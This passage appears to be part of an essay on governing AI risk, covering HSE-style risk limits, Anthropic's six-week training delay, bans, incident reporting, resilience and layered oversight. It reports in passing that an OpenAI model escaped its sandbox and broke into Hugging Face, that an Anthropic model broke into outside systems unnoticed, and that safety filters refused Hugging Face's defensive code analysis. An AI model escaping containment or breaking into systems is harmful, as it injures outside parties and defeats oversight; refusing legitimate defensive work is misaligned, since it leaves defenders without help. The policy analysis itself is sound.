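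The price is also doubtful, because HSE's figure reflects the value of slightly reducing many people's risk of death. HSE warns that it isn't the value of an actual person's life, and it makes even less sense to use it as the price of everyone dying.

Limits on individual risk aren't enough to decide how much risk to accept, because they don't account for the number of people exposed. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be exactly at HSE's upper limit for the public, but the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year.

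The limit for large accidents is much stricter. For an accident that kills fifty people, it is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year, which averages one death per century. Keeping the same average for an accident that killed eight billion people would require a yearly risk below 1 in 800 billion, which nobody could demonstrate. HSE meant this limit only for industrial sites, so the 1 in 800 billion figure is an illustration. But HSE accepts that society may refuse some risks because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood".

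The risk from AI falls mostly on people who did not choose to accept it. When a company wanted to run a dangerous plant at Canvey Island, elected ministers decided whether the neighbours should have to live with it. An AI company usually decides for itself whether to release a model, and it earns the revenue if all goes well. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's tests were safe enough, and future generations can't take part in these decisions.

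Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that governments should be able to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. The forecaster Eli Lifland agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project. Lifland expects officials to make many disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

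### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

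*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay applies to one large training run, while Anthropic's other research continues.

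The same model suggests that delaying the use of new AI models for research on making AI more capable would do more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for this research. If it kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone full automation by about two months.

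These estimates cover when dangerous AI will arrive, but not how safe it will be. Suppose a new model brings a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster each year. Delaying it by three days avoids a risk of about 1 in 120,000. If the work done during the delay also makes the model 10% safer for its first year, that avoids a further risk of 1 in 10,000, about twelve times as much. So a delay that hardly slows AI down can still be worthwhile, but only if the company uses the time to make the model safer.

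Voluntary delays also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI paused some training too, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that such steps were good but ad hoc, and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if all the leading companies took part and could prove it.

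Amodei thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead over China. Both worry that if one side delays, another may carry on the work.

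### Bans and limits on use

The only way to eliminate a technology's accident risk is not to build it. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen and very hard to contain. HSE reports that such bans are rare because most risks can now be controlled, and that industry had alternatives to this chemical. A ban on advanced AI would be harder to define and enforce, and people who expected large benefits from AI would have more reason to break it.

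Limiting where people use a technology is a milder option. HSE normally advises against new housing where a nearby chemical plant would expose residents to a risk of death above 10 in a million a year. Fewer people are then in danger if the plant explodes, though the plant itself is no safer. Refusing permission for a house is also much cheaper than dealing with the risk after a family has moved in. Similarly, it's easier to keep an AI system out of a hospital or power grid than to remove it once the staff depend on it.

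These limits tend to weaken over time, because normalization of deviance can erode a rule as easily as it erodes a machine's safety margin. A hospital may allow an AI system to suggest doses only if a doctor checks each one, then drop the check on night shifts because the system has never been wrong.

### Investigation and reporting

Barkett and colleagues want a body for AI like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes independently of both the industry and the regulator, and publishes its findings in full. The investigators who examined OpenAI's July accident had much less freedom. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the regulator may not adopt them. Barkett and colleagues note that FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about the 737 MAX's certification.

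People can investigate an accident only if they know about it. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, points out that the July accident would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. California's law counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. This leaves out most near misses, which are the least harmful way to learn. The EU's code is broader and gives its signatories two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm.

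Aviation goes further by letting pilots and controllers report their own mistakes confidentially, usually with some protection from penalties, through a system NASA has run since 1976. A similar system for AI might help, particularly when engineers see a problem their managers would like to ignore. It would still miss problems nobody had noticed. For example, Anthropic did not discover until August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January.

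### Recovering from an accident

Unlike most safeguards, resilience, the ability to limit the damage and recover, doesn't require people to predict the accident. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for a faulty AI update, a cyberattack or a flood. If resilience halves the harm from every accident, it lowers the expected harm as much as making accidents half as common would.

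Safeguards can hinder recovery. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with American AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, because examining malicious code looks much like writing it. Bailey reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers instead. AI developers could fix this by giving trusted defenders special access, but they would have to arrange that access before the next accident.

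Resilience helps least with the worst accidents, because humanity could not recover from extinction. It may also encourage people to take more risks, as better brakes did with the Munich taxi drivers.

### Institutions can fail together too

Like technical safeguards, regulators, auditors and reporting rules cannot remove all risk, however many are added. Each institution is another safeguard, and what it adds depends on how often it catches cases that the others miss.

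Suppose a company's own tests miss 10% of dangerous models. A regulator who only reads the company's results might miss 90% of those models, because their results look fine. Together they would let through 9% of dangerous models, hardly fewer than the company would alone. If the regulator ran different tests and missed only 30% of the models the company had missed, they would let through 3%.

This is a good argument for another of Amodei's proposals, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. They could see problems that never reach a published report. But they might come to share the employees' assumptions, or hope for a job at the company. Someone other than the company should therefore pay them, and the company should not be able to choose which of their findings to publish.
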